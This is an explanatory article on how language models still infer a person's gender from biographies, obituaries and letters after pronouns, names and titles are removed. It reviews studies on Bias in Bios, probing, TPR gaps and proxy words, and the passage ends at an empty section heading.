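# Gender leakage in language models after gendered words are removed from text

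## What does it mean to remove gender from a text, and why do people do it?

Removing gender from a text means deleting its explicit gender indicators, the words that state a person's gender outright. These are mainly pronouns, titles such as Mr and Ms, and gendered first names. Researchers call this deletion scrubbing. Developers scrub text in the hope that a program that sorts job candidates or medical records will treat men and women alike if it never receives their gender. Gender leakage is the degree to which a model can still predict whether a text is about a man or a woman after scrubbing.

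Suppose an editor removes the name and every "he" or "she" from a surgeon's biography, leaving a medical school, a hospital and a list of operations. A model that has learned only which gender most surgeons are will still guess "male", and it will usually be right. Saran and George report a similar case with a real biography in *Bias Aware AI*. A model classed the subject as male, and a word-by-word breakdown showed that "engineering" and "research" pushed the prediction towards male while "hospital" pushed it towards female.

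People make the same inference. *When a stereotype dumbfounds* (Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues, 2022) studies a riddle about fifty years old in which a father dies in a car accident, and the surgeon who receives his injured son refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own child. People still fail to realize that the surgeon might be the boy's mother.

### How BERT learns from text

A language model is a program that learns the patterns of a language by predicting words in a very large body of text. A pretrained model has already had this general training when a developer obtains it. Much of the research on leakage uses BERT, which Google released in October 2018, or a close relative such as RoBERTa. BERT is far smaller than the chatbots of 2026 and does not write replies. It turns a text into numbers, which developers use to sort the text with a classifier.

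BERT was trained to fill in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, split about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books into tokens (words or pieces of words) and picked 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the last 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the marker never appears in ordinary text. BERT then used the words on both sides to assign a probability to every entry in its 30,000-token vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusted the model's parameters (110 million in the smaller version) to make the original token more probable. This requires no hand-labelled data because the original token is the correct answer. At the same time, BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence really followed another.

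Pronouns are among the words removed. In the sentence "___ is determined to be a successful surgeon", both "he" and "she" are grammatical, so a model's best guess depends on which pronoun appears more often near that job in its training text. According to AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender related language* (2024), "doctor" and "CEO" appear more often with male pronouns in such text, and "nurse" and "secretary" with female ones. A model that favours "he" for the surgeon will fill more blanks correctly than one that treats the pronouns alike, so training reinforces that preference. The surgeon sentence follows one of 51 patterns that *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) combined with 60 occupations to compare the probabilities BERT gives to "he" and "she". Deleting the pronouns from a surgeon's biography leaves the word "surgeon",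 or mentions of operations that imply it, and BERT still associates that job with men.

### Representations, fine-tuning and probes

The smaller version of BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, which twelve successive layers recompute based on the surrounding tokens. Every text starts with a special token, and for classification, that token's final list serves as the representation of the whole text. Nobody assigns meanings to the 768 numbers in advance, so an engineer cannot look up the one for gender and set it to zero.

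Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to a particular task. A developer adds a new output layer and trains the model on labelled examples, adjusting all the parameters. For a task with 28 possible answers, the new layer adds 28 × 768, or 21,504, weights to the 110 million parameters from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that every fine-tuning result in their paper can be obtained within an hour on a single one of Google's specialised processors. A developer who scrubs the labelled examples changes only this last stage, because the model has already been pretrained on books and Wikipedia articles that kept all their pronouns.

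To find out what a model's representations contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a property, here gender, from those representations. They freeze the model, run texts through it and train the probe on the resulting representations. If the probe predicts gender well, gender can be extracted from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes ways this result can mislead, several of which apply to gender.

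A probe's score means little without a baseline. In one set of Wikipedia biographies that Saran and George used, 83% of the subjects are men, so a probe that always answered "male" would score 83%. A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang (as described by Belinkov) train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract its score from the first probe's. After this subtraction, simple linear probes tend to score higher than more complex ones.

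The most serious limit of probing is that it can show that a model encodes information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still recover that property from the models. Recovering gender from an occupation classifier therefore does not show that the classifier discriminates.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

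Measuring this requires many texts with known gender and a realistic task. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the collection that much later work uses. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines of English text that began with two capitalised words resembling a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the official US list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, processed sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies, including 118,400 of professors, the largest group, and 1,406 of rappers, the smallest. The median length was 72 tokens. Later papers often call them LinkedIn biographies, but the original paper describes a crawl of the open web. The copy on the sharing site Hugging Face has 396,189 biographies.

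The task is to predict a person's occupation. The first sentence of the text names the occupation, so the classifier gets only the rest. The task simulates a step in online recruiting that a program could automate, in which recruiters browse websites to identify candidates' occupations.

Many of the occupations lean heavily towards one gender. In a medical subset that *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) uses, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

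The gender labels come from the pronouns in each biography. People usually write their own professional biographies in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronoun as likely self-identification, though they acknowledge that they cannot be sure who wrote each text. They also acknowledge that a binary label is a simplification that erases people who fit neither category. Saran and George left non-binary people out of their study. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) present a method in *TaCo* that could handle more than two categories, but they found no dataset to test it on. In this research, "male" and "female" therefore mean "he" and "she" on a web page, and the results don't cover people who use neither pronoun.

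### What scrubbing deletes

De-Arteaga and colleagues edited each biography by deleting the subject's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. They illustrate this with an invented nurse, Nancy Lee.

| Part of the biography | Before | What the classifier receives after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. | Nothing, because this sentence contains the answer |
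| Education | She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998. | graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998. |
| Experience | Nancy has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes. | has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes. |

With those two words removed, a human reader could still guess that the text describes a nurse, and from that guess that the nurse is a woman. The list of words to remove also leaves out "husband", "mother", "woman" and surnames.

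De-Arteaga and colleagues delete gendered words, but other researchers replace them. Jourdan and colleagues change every first name to "Sam" and use a dictionary to swap other gendered words. Saran and George first change titles to "Mx.", then pronouns to "they", and finally names to "This person" and nouns such as "son" or "actress" to "child" or "performer". *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) gave every applicant female names and pronouns in letters of recommendation to a medical residency programme, and models still identified the applicant's actual gender 63% of the time. Because "scrubbed" can mean anything from a dozen deleted words to a rewritten text, results from different studies are not strictly comparable.

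### Leakage, proxies and the TPR gap

Leakage can mean that gender is predictable from the scrubbed text or from a model's representation of that text. Researchers measure the first by training a whole model to predict gender from the words, and the second with a probe. Jourdan and colleagues took the first approach, and RoBERTa reached about 90% on scrubbed biographies. With either method, part of the result comes from occupation. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Jourdan, 2024) calculates that occupation alone allows a correct guess 62% of the time in Bias in Bios. The rest is within-occupation leakage, which shows up when researchers compare men and women who do the same job. An occupation classifier has to keep information about occupation, so a developer could hope to remove only the within-occupation part without damaging the task.

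Gender leaks through proxies, which are words that correlate with gender without stating it. "Air force" is a proxy in newspaper obituaries because the people whose obituaries mention it are overwhelmingly men.

Whether any of this harms anyone is a separate matter, and the usual yardstick for it is the true positive rate gap, or TPR gap. For one occupation, it is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, minus the same share for men:

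TPR gap = P(predicted surgeon | woman, surgeon) − P(predicted surgeon | man, surgeon)

A simple classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues tested on text with names and pronouns left in recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, it would be more likely to miss a woman than a man. A gap of zero would mean that the classifier recognises both equally often, though it could still be using gender.

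### Why developers scrub

Scrubbing is appealing in large part because it takes only a word list and a few lines of code, and it works with any model. Jourdan calls it the most classic technique against gender bias in text and says industry commonly uses it, but that it reduces the bias only partially. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, scrubbing the biographies also left the classifiers' overall accuracy about the same.

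Removing gender also follows a principle called fairness through unawareness, which holds that a decision is fair if the protected attribute, here gender, is not among the inputs. The rule is easy to state and check, which suits lawyers and compliance officers, but it gives little protection when other inputs carry the same information. De-Arteaga and colleagues name compliance with laws and regulations as a motive for scrubbing, alongside fairness. Where a law or company policy forbids the use of gender, deleting it is the obvious way to comply.

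Other legal standards concern how a system behaves. Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers*, note that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act classed recommending job candidates as high-risk. They take the proposal to require suitable statistical properties with regard to discrimination. Deleting pronouns does not by itself meet that requirement.

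Scrubbing has an appealing precedent in blind orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the candidate from the jury. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the practice with a significant improvement in orchestras' gender diversity, but note that the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes, which may reveal their gender. Orchestras commonly roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Scrubbing similarly hides the explicit signs of gender but leaves subtler ones in the text.

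If anything, the comparison makes scrubbing look better than it is. An orchestra loses nothing by silencing a player's footsteps, because they have nothing to do with how well the person plays. In a biography, however, the clues to gender are often also clues to occupation. "Weight loss surgery" and "patient support" may hint at Nancy Lee's gender, but a classifier also needs them to work out that she is a nurse.

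## How well can a model guess gender once the pronouns and names are gone?

On Bias in Bios biographies with gendered words removed, models guess a person's gender correctly about two times in three when the test compares equal numbers of men and women in the same occupation. RoBERTa gets nine in ten right on the natural mix of people and jobs, where occupation can also help it guess gender, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

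### Two experiments on the same biographies

To test whether scrubbing removes all information about gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues built a sample in which occupation could not help predict it. They dropped every occupation with fewer than 1,000 men or 1,000 women in the training data and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of the remaining 21. This gave 42,000 biographies, split evenly between men and women in every occupation. They balanced the validation and test samples in the same way. However, a table in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) shows only 17 occupations with at least 1,000 of each gender in the full dataset, so the actual threshold or sampling was probably looser. The exact number of occupations doesn't matter to the result, because it depends on the balance between men and women.

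De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained two kinds of classifier to predict gender from the scrubbed text. A logistic regression on a bag of words, which records the words a text contains but not their order, reached 65.5% accuracy. A recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence in both directions, reached 68.2%. Random guessing would reach 50%. Taking word order into account added less than three points, which suggests that most of the signal lies in the choice of words.

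Jourdan and colleagues used the whole dataset with its natural imbalances. They fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa to predict gender from the original biographies and another to predict it from scrubbed ones, each for five passes through the data. The first reached 99% accuracy and the second 90%. Scrubbing therefore increased errors tenfold, but left enough information to predict most people's gender. The researchers report these figures in an appendix to a paper about erasing gender from representations, and don't break them down by occupation.

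### Total leakage and within-occupation leakage

Let G stand for a person's gender, X for the scrubbed text and Y for the occupation. Total leakage exists if the text changes the probability of either gender at all:

P(G | X) ≠ P(G)

A biography that describes work on a hospital ward can meet this condition merely because it suggests a nurse, and most nurses in the data are women. Within-occupation leakage exists if the text still changes the probability for a reader who already knows the occupation:

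P(G | X, Y) ≠ P(G | Y)

De-Arteaga and colleagues state what would have to be true for this leakage to be absent. Within each occupation, any given scrubbed text would have to be equally probable for a man and for a woman:

P(X | G = female, Y) = P(X | G = male, Y)

Under that condition, a classifier could do no better than always guess the more common gender in the occupation. In a balanced sample that would score 50%, so scores of 65.5% and 68.2% show that the condition is false. The condition would also force the TPR gap to zero for any occupation classifier that receives only the scrubbed text, because it would get the same mix of inputs for men and women in the same job. If a gap remains after scrubbing, the text must therefore still leak gender within occupations. Leakage doesn't always produce a gap, however, because a classifier can receive information about gender without using it.

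Total leakage mixes the occupational part with the rest, and information theory shows how they add up. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(G; X, Y) = I(G; Y) + I(G; X | Y)

The left side is what text and occupation together reveal about gender. The first term on the right is what occupation alone reveals, and the last term is within-occupation leakage. A biography usually makes the occupation clear, so the left side is close to total leakage. In Bias in Bios, gender has almost exactly one bit of uncertainty, and the counts by occupation imply that knowing someone's job removes a little under a tenth of it.

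An uneven distribution of gender across labels also affects what a model learns. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) compares classifiers trained on data with a protected attribute spread evenly across the task's labels to classifiers trained on uneven data, and finds that the attribute leaks more strongly from the latter. Gender is unevenly distributed across the occupation labels in Bias in Bios, so a leakage figure from the full dataset should be higher than one from a balanced sample, even with the same model and the same scrubbing.

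### What a guess about surgeons proves

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data that De-Arteaga and colleagues used. A rule that answers "male" for every surgeon is therefore right 85.4% of the time, although it misclassifies every woman. The rule requires only a count of past surgeons, with no stereotype from pretraining or hidden cue in the text.

High accuracy on surgeons can thus occur without any within-occupation leakage. Leakage can also be present without changing accuracy. Suppose a phrase is twice as common in the biographies of female surgeons as in those of male surgeons. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a surgeon whose biography contains the phrase is a woman rise from 146:854 to 292:854, which raises the probability from 14.6% to 25.5%. "Male" is still the better guess, so a classifier that maximises accuracy still answers "male" and scores 85.4%. The phrase would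 have to be almost six times as common among the women (854 ÷ 146 ≈ 5.8) to change the answer. In a balanced sample, any difference in frequency makes one gender the better guess, so the same phrase would raise the score.

To show more than the base rate, a test has to include equal numbers of men and women from the same occupation, or score the two genders separately and average the results. A classifier's recall for women is the share of women it labels as women, and its recall for men is the share of men it labels as men. A rule that always answers "male" has a recall of 100% for men and 0% for women, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing.

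*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* uses only letters for applicants to anesthesiology training, so the specialty is constant, but 69% of the applicants are men. The best model reached 63% accuracy on de-gendered letters. The paper calls this well above chance, but always answering "male" would score 69%. The letters do leak some gender, because DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled 40% of the women's letters as female but only 26% of the men's, which gives an average recall of about 57%.

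A later step in the same study shows how misleading accuracy can be. The researchers masked the words that seemed most indicative of gender and retrained their models. The accuracy of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 61% to 69%, but its average recall was 50% because it had in effect learned to answer "male" every time.

### Why 68% and 90% do not conflict

Jourdan and colleagues' RoBERTa could use differences in the jobs men and women hold to guess gender, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers could not. For that reason alone, their scores are not directly comparable. RoBERTa's advantage is smaller than the surgeon example suggests, though, because most people in the dataset are not surgeons.

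According to the counts in Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, 53.9% of the training biographies are men's, so always answering "male" across the dataset scores 53.9%. Answering with the majority gender of each occupation scores 62.7%, in line with the 62% that Jourdan and colleagues calculate. The gain is modest because the two largest occupations are close to even. By the counts from Prost and colleagues, 55% of the professors and 51% of the physicians are men. (The headings for men and women in their table are evidently swapped, since as printed they would make 91% of the nurses men.)

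The same counts give a lower bound on RoBERTa's accuracy within occupations. In six of them (professor, physician, journalist, painter, poet and personal trainer), neither gender exceeds 55%, so knowing the occupation hardly helps. Together, these six supply 49% of the biographies. RoBERTa guessed wrong for 10% of people overall. Even if all those errors fell in these six occupations, it would have been right for roughly 80% of the people in them (1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.49), assuming that the test biographies resemble the dataset as a whole. Much of the gap between 68% and 90% must therefore come from something other than occupation.

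One possible explanation is the amount of training data. Jourdan and colleagues trained on some 280,000 biographies, 70% of a set of about 400,000, while the balanced sample had 42,000. Their model, RoBERTa, was also stronger. It had been pretrained on a huge body of text, whereas the recurrent network started with pretrained vectors for individual words and had to learn everything else from the sample.

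A stronger model probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared nine pretrained models by training a small network to predict gender from their output on scrubbed biographies from synthetic résumés. Accuracy was 74.5% with averaged word vectors from fastText, the weakest of the nine, and 80.2% with a large commercial model from OpenAI, less than six points higher. BERT and RoBERTa fell in between, at about 77%. The pretrained models stayed frozen, so full fine-tuning, which Jourdan and colleagues used, could well extract more.

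The two studies also removed names and gendered words differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues could take each subject's first name from the opening words of the biography. Jourdan and colleagues relied on a general list of first names, so a name missing from the list stayed in the text and could reveal the person's gender. However, their dictionary of gendered words would normally catch more than De-Arteaga and colleagues' list of eleven. Nobody appears to have run either experiment with the other's removal method, so the contribution of each cause is unknown.

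### RoBERTa with occupation held constant

The closest result for a BERT-type model comes from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupation, then trained a probe to predict gender from the model's representations of biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each profession. They report compression, which measures how many times shorter a record of everyone's gender becomes when the probe's predictions are used to encode it. A value of 1 means the probe doesn't help. Compression was 4.12 for models fine-tuned on the original biographies and 1.70 for models fine-tuned on scrubbed ones, so scrubbing made gender much harder to extract but did not remove it, even with occupation held constant. Compression does not convert into accuracy, so these values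 can't be compared with 68% or 90%. The probe was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it could not adjust RoBERTa. A model trained end to end to predict gender might extract more information about it.

Prost and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict occupation and then probed its last layer for gender. The probe was 68% accurate on scrubbed text, the same as De-Arteaga and colleagues' network. But Prost and colleagues did not balance the data, so always guessing the more common gender would score 62.7%. Their probe beats that baseline by only about five points, compared with 18 for De-Arteaga and colleagues' network. A layer trained to tell occupations apart may not preserve clues to gender that don't help with that task.

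| Study | What predicts gender | Men and women in the data | Before scrubbing | After scrubbing | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Bag of words | Equal in each occupation | Not reported | 65.5% | 50% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Recurrent network | Equal in each occupation | Not reported | 68.2% | 50% |
| Prost and colleagues | Probe on an occupation classifier | Natural mix | 86% | 68% | 62.7% |
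| Jourdan and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Natural mix | 99% | 90% | 62.7% |
| *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* | DistilBERT, fine-tuned | One specialty, 69% men | 99.9% | 63.3% | 69% |

This table has no result for a BERT-type model trained end to end to predict gender, as Jourdan and colleagues did, on biographies balanced as De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced theirs. No published study appears to report one. The floor of 80% in the near-even occupations suggests that the result would be well above 68%, at least with Jourdan and colleagues' scrubbing and amount of training data.

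Even that experiment would leave open what "the same occupation" means. De-Arteaga and colleagues created the category "professor" by merging all professor titles, such as "economics professor". A biography about nursing education and one about electrical engineering can both carry that label, and the field may help a model guess gender much as an occupation does. Professors make up about 60% of the people in the six near-even occupations, so differences between fields could account for much of the 80% floor. Surgeons also have specialties. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the leakage could arise because men and women describe themselves differently or because they specialise in different things within an occupation, but their accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

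The recommendation letters come closest to holding specialty constant, and they have the weakest gender signal of all, with an average recall of about 57%. That fits the idea that part of the apparent gender leakage within occupations comes from finer detail about people's work. The comparison is loose, though, because people other than the subjects wrote the letters, there were only 8,992 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned only two of DistilBERT's six layers.

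## Which remaining words give gender away?

The words that most clearly reveal gender after scrubbing are those that short removal lists miss, such as "women" and "husband". Words about jobs, military service, family and illness also reveal it, as do many ordinary words that are each weakly associated with men or women. A developer can delete "husband" without losing much of a biography, but deleting every word that correlates with gender would remove much of the text.

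### Attention in Bias in Bios

The recurrent network that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained has an attention mechanism, which gives every word in a biography a weight. The weights in one biography add up to 1. If h₁ to h_T are the lists of numbers that represent the T words in their context, and α₁ to α_T are their weights, the network represents the whole text as

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

A word with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to this sum. When predicting Bill Gates's occupation from a Wikipedia extract, the network gave "software" and "architect" very large weights and predicted "software engineer".

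To find cues to gender, the researchers took the network that predicts gender from scrubbed text and added up the weights that each word received across the balanced test biographies. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the largest totals over several training runs. None of them is among the eleven words that De-Arteaga and colleagues delete. These words don't necessarily describe the biography's subject. A lawyer's biography might mention "women" because she represents them in court. Adding up the weights favours common words, so a rare word that almost always reveals gender, such as "sorority", could rank low.

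The researchers then checked whether an occupation classifier also gives these words weight. They trained one version on the original biographies and another on biographies scrubbed of pronouns and names. The second version gave "women" more weight than the first did in every occupation, and the other four words showed a similar pattern. The increases for "husband" and "wife" were smaller than for "women". De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses proxies for gender when it lacks explicit indicators. "Women" also received weight in occupations with little or no TPR gap. The researchers suggest that gender might help the classifier tell apart similar occupations with different shares of women, such as physician and surgeon.

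In a test reported in an appendix, the researchers gave biographies that still contained "she" to the network trained on scrubbed text. Although the word was absent from its training biographies, this network gave "she" much more weight than the network trained with pronouns did. The researchers attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which carry information about words missing from the training biographies. A developer who scrubs the training data but not the texts the finished system processes could therefore make the system more sensitive to pronouns.

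However, attention is an uncertain guide to what a model relies on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often don't correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they often got the same prediction after setting the largest weight to zero. The survey also describes a partial defence by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who found that a simpler network performed better when given the attention weights a recurrent network had learned, so the weights must contain some useful information about words.

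The five words are still convincing cues to gender because their meanings make the link obvious. The evidence that the occupation classifier depends on them is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report a more direct test, such as deleting "women" from the biographies and counting how many predicted occupations change.

### Why a longer list is not enough

De-Arteaga and colleagues also plotted every word's correlation with gender against its frequency, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible. Weak cues can add up. Suppose that a text is equally likely to be about a man or a woman, and that its words occur independently. Each word w then multiplies the odds that the subject is a woman by P(w | woman) ÷ P(w | man). Ten words that are each 1.2 times as common in texts about women raise the odds to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.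 An editor might not regard any of the ten as gendered. The information in real words overlaps, so the actual increase would be smaller.

*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* tests a longer list. The researchers masked the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives most indicative of each gender. They made one list from word frequencies and another with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's prediction. Cues for women included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children", and cues for men included "military", "combat" and "humble".

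Masking these words made little difference to the two BERT-type models. DistilBERT's average recall for men and women went from 57% to 56% with the SHAP list and stayed at 57% with the frequency list. RoBERTa's went from 55% to 57% with the SHAP list and to 54% with the frequency list. There was little gender signal to remove, but masking up to sixty of the most suspicious words removed hardly any of it.

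The letters also show how hard it is to identify the words that give gender away. "Compassionate" scored only 13% higher in women's letters than in men's. "Leadership" also scored higher in women's letters, but it was a cue for men when measured by masking. Masking it changed DistilBERT's prediction from male to female about nine times and from female to male only three times.

A word list made for one collection may also work poorly on another. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) ranked words and two-word phrases in the opening sections of English Wikipedia biographies by how strongly they were associated with each gender. For people born before 1900, the top three for women were "her husband", "women's" and "actress", and the top three for men were "served", "elected" and "politician". For people born later, "her husband" dropped out of the women's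 top three, and the men's top three became "played", "league" and "football".

Words about family, relationships or gender itself made up 15% of the 200 terms most associated with women in the older group, compared with 2% for men. In the newer group the shares were 9.5% and 3%, and the difference in topics was no longer statistically significant. Most terms in both groups were about other topics, and many of these probably reflect the jobs that men and women held, because Wagner and colleagues did not compare people within the same occupation for this ranking.

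Words that still reveal gender are often ones an occupation classifier needs. Jourdan and colleagues split the representations of a RoBERTa occupation classifier into components and estimated how much each mattered for predicting gender and occupation. A component containing pronouns had an importance of 32% for gender and only 5% for occupation, so removing it should do little harm to occupation prediction. Another component contained information from the biographies of people in professions dominated by one gender, such as dietitians and software engineers. Its importance was 16% for gender and 12% for occupation, so removing it would harm the prediction of both.

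Human readers also lack a clear boundary between gendered and neutral words. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with each of 316 physical attributes, such as a defined jawline. For 53% of the attributes, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. These associations varied widely in strength, so any cut-off for a removal list would be arbitrary.

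### Biographies and obituaries at Buffalo

In a student report from the University at Buffalo, Saran and George removed more words than De-Arteaga and colleagues did. They used three collections of texts and labelled each person by whether the text contained more masculine or more feminine pronouns. The first collection, WikiBios, has 728,321 short biographies that average 117 words. The second has 99,994 longer Wikipedia biographies, and the third has 26,661 *New York Times* obituaries that average 762 words.

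The researchers first removed titles, then pronouns as well, and finally names and gendered nouns. When the name-detection software found no name, they replaced the first two words of the text, where the subject's name usually appears. They tested three models: a bag-of-words classifier, a fine-tuned BERT, and LLaMA-2, a general language model with 13 billion parameters. They gave LLaMA-2 no training for the task and asked it to guess each person's gender and explain the guess.

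| Collection | Always guessing "male" | Bag of words, step 1 → step 3 | BERT, step 1 → step 3 | LLaMA-2, step 1 → step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios | 83% | 91.1% → 86.5% | 92.3% → 88.2% | 95.2% → 82.8% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 70% | 94.7% → 92.7% | 93.2% → 87.7% | Not reported |
| *New York Times* obituaries | 82% | 93.5% → 89.2% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 97.9% → 86.5% |

Saran and George don't give accuracies for step 2, and it is unclear what their step 1 figures measure. Their main description says step 1 changes only titles, which would leave in the pronouns that determine the labels. A fine-tuned BERT should then score close to 100%, as Jourdan and colleagues' RoBERTa did on unscrubbed biographies, but it scored 92.3% on WikiBios. Elsewhere they describe the step 1 text as having no pronouns, which fits the scores better. The drop in accuracy from step 1 to step 3 therefore doesn't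 reliably show the effect of deleting pronouns.

Some of the final scores are not well above chance, although the report describes them all that way. On WikiBios, the bag-of-words model beats a rule that always answers "male" by only 3.5 points, and LLaMA-2 scores slightly below that rule. LLaMA-2 may still have detected some gender information. It wasn't trained on WikiBios's mix of men and women, so it could have labelled many women correctly but lost accuracy by labelling too many men as women. Separate scores for men and women would show whether it did, but Saran and George don't report them.

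BERT's 96.4% on the obituaries is much stronger evidence. If the test obituaries have the same mix as the collection, 18% are about women, and BERT mislabelled only 3.6% of all the obituaries. Even if every mistake concerned a woman, it labelled 80% of the women correctly (14.4 ÷ 18). For the bag of words on WikiBios, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 21% of the women. BERT also usually saw only the beginning of an obituary, because it can read at most 512 tokens.

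Saran and George did not balance occupations, so their results do not isolate leakage within occupations. The software also missed some names, especially non-Western names and names with several parts, which may have raised the scores.

### Family, illness and the army

The bag-of-words classifier gives each word a coefficient that pushes the prediction towards one gender. Saran and George list "husband", "married", "daughter", "nurse" and "breast cancer" among the strongest words for women. For men, the list includes "army", "navy", "football", "Harvard" and "heart attack". Their report's figures disagree in places, and the earlier paper it extends appears to have no public copy. One passage gives "wife" a large coefficient towards male, while a table shows it pointing towards female. Either could be true, because "his wife" indicates a man and "the wife of" usually indicates a woman.

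Saran and George also used SHAP to find the words that most influenced BERT's predictions in 200 randomly chosen obituaries, and sorted those words by topic. At this stage they had replaced titles and pronouns but left names and words such as "husband" in place.

| Topic of the influential words | Share for men | Share for women |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 41% | 29% |
| Family and relationships | 18% | 34% |
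| Health | 8% | 19% |
| Universities and military | 22% | 7% |
| Other, including words such as "of" | 11% | 11% |

Women's obituaries thus reveal gender more through words about family and illness, and men's more through words about work and institutions. Obituaries often describe people born when few women could join the army or attend Harvard, so these proportions may not hold for modern professional biographies.

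A coefficient can also mislead about a single word. *Wikigender* (Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés, 2022) trained a similar classifier on the opening sections of 187,698 Wikipedia biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. "Midfielder" was one of the five strongest predictors that a biography was a woman's, although the word appears more often in men's biographies. It usually occurs alongside "football" and "footballer", which already push the prediction strongly towards male. The coefficient for "midfielder" measures only what the word adds to that prediction, which is a correction towards female.

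The *Wikigender* classifier was 62.9% accurate with common nouns and adjectives and only 54.6% with adjectives alone, against 50% for guessing. A biography's subject matter therefore seems to reveal more about gender than the writer's choice of adjectives. Some of the adjectives probably reflect subject matter too. "Offensive" and "defensive" were among the strongest indicators for men, and *Wikigender* counts "offensive" as negative in tone, but both words probably describe positions on a team, since the collection includes many athletes.

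### Neutral replacements that become cues

Replacing a gendered word with a neutral one keeps the sentence grammatical, but the new word can become a cue itself. In Saran and George's data, "performer" (for "actor" and "actress") pointed towards women, and so did "child" (for "son" and "daughter"). (Their table also lists a much smaller coefficient for "performer" towards men, perhaps from another collection.)

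Differences in word frequency are enough to explain why a classifier can still predict gender from a neutral word, even if it hasn't learned to treat that word as a stand-in for the original. If "actress" appears in a larger share of women's biographies than "actor" does in men's, replacing both with "performer" will make "performer" more common in women's biographies. A neutral word hides gender only if the words it replaces were equally common for men and women.

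*Wikigender* contains a clearer example, because occupation can't explain it. Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés changed both "man" and "woman" to "person", and "person" became one of the words most strongly associated with women. Writers evidently use "woman" in women's biographies, whether for the subject or for other women, more often than they use "man" in men's biographies, and the replacement preserved that difference in frequency.

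Gender can leak through word choice even when the facts are identical. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 real job-seekers' profiles, which contained no names, with 20 male and 20 female names. Several language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then wrote a German résumé for each pairing, or 1,200 résumés per model. The researchers removed the names and neutralised gendered forms, for instance by changing "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater". A simple word-based classifier could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for a woman's name.

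Leininger and colleagues trace the leakage to small differences in how often the models used formally neutral synonyms. Every profile appeared equally often with male and female names, so neither occupation nor specialty could be the source. The experiment covers only text written by language models, so it can't show how much of the leakage in biographies written by people has the same cause.

### How "air" became a word for men

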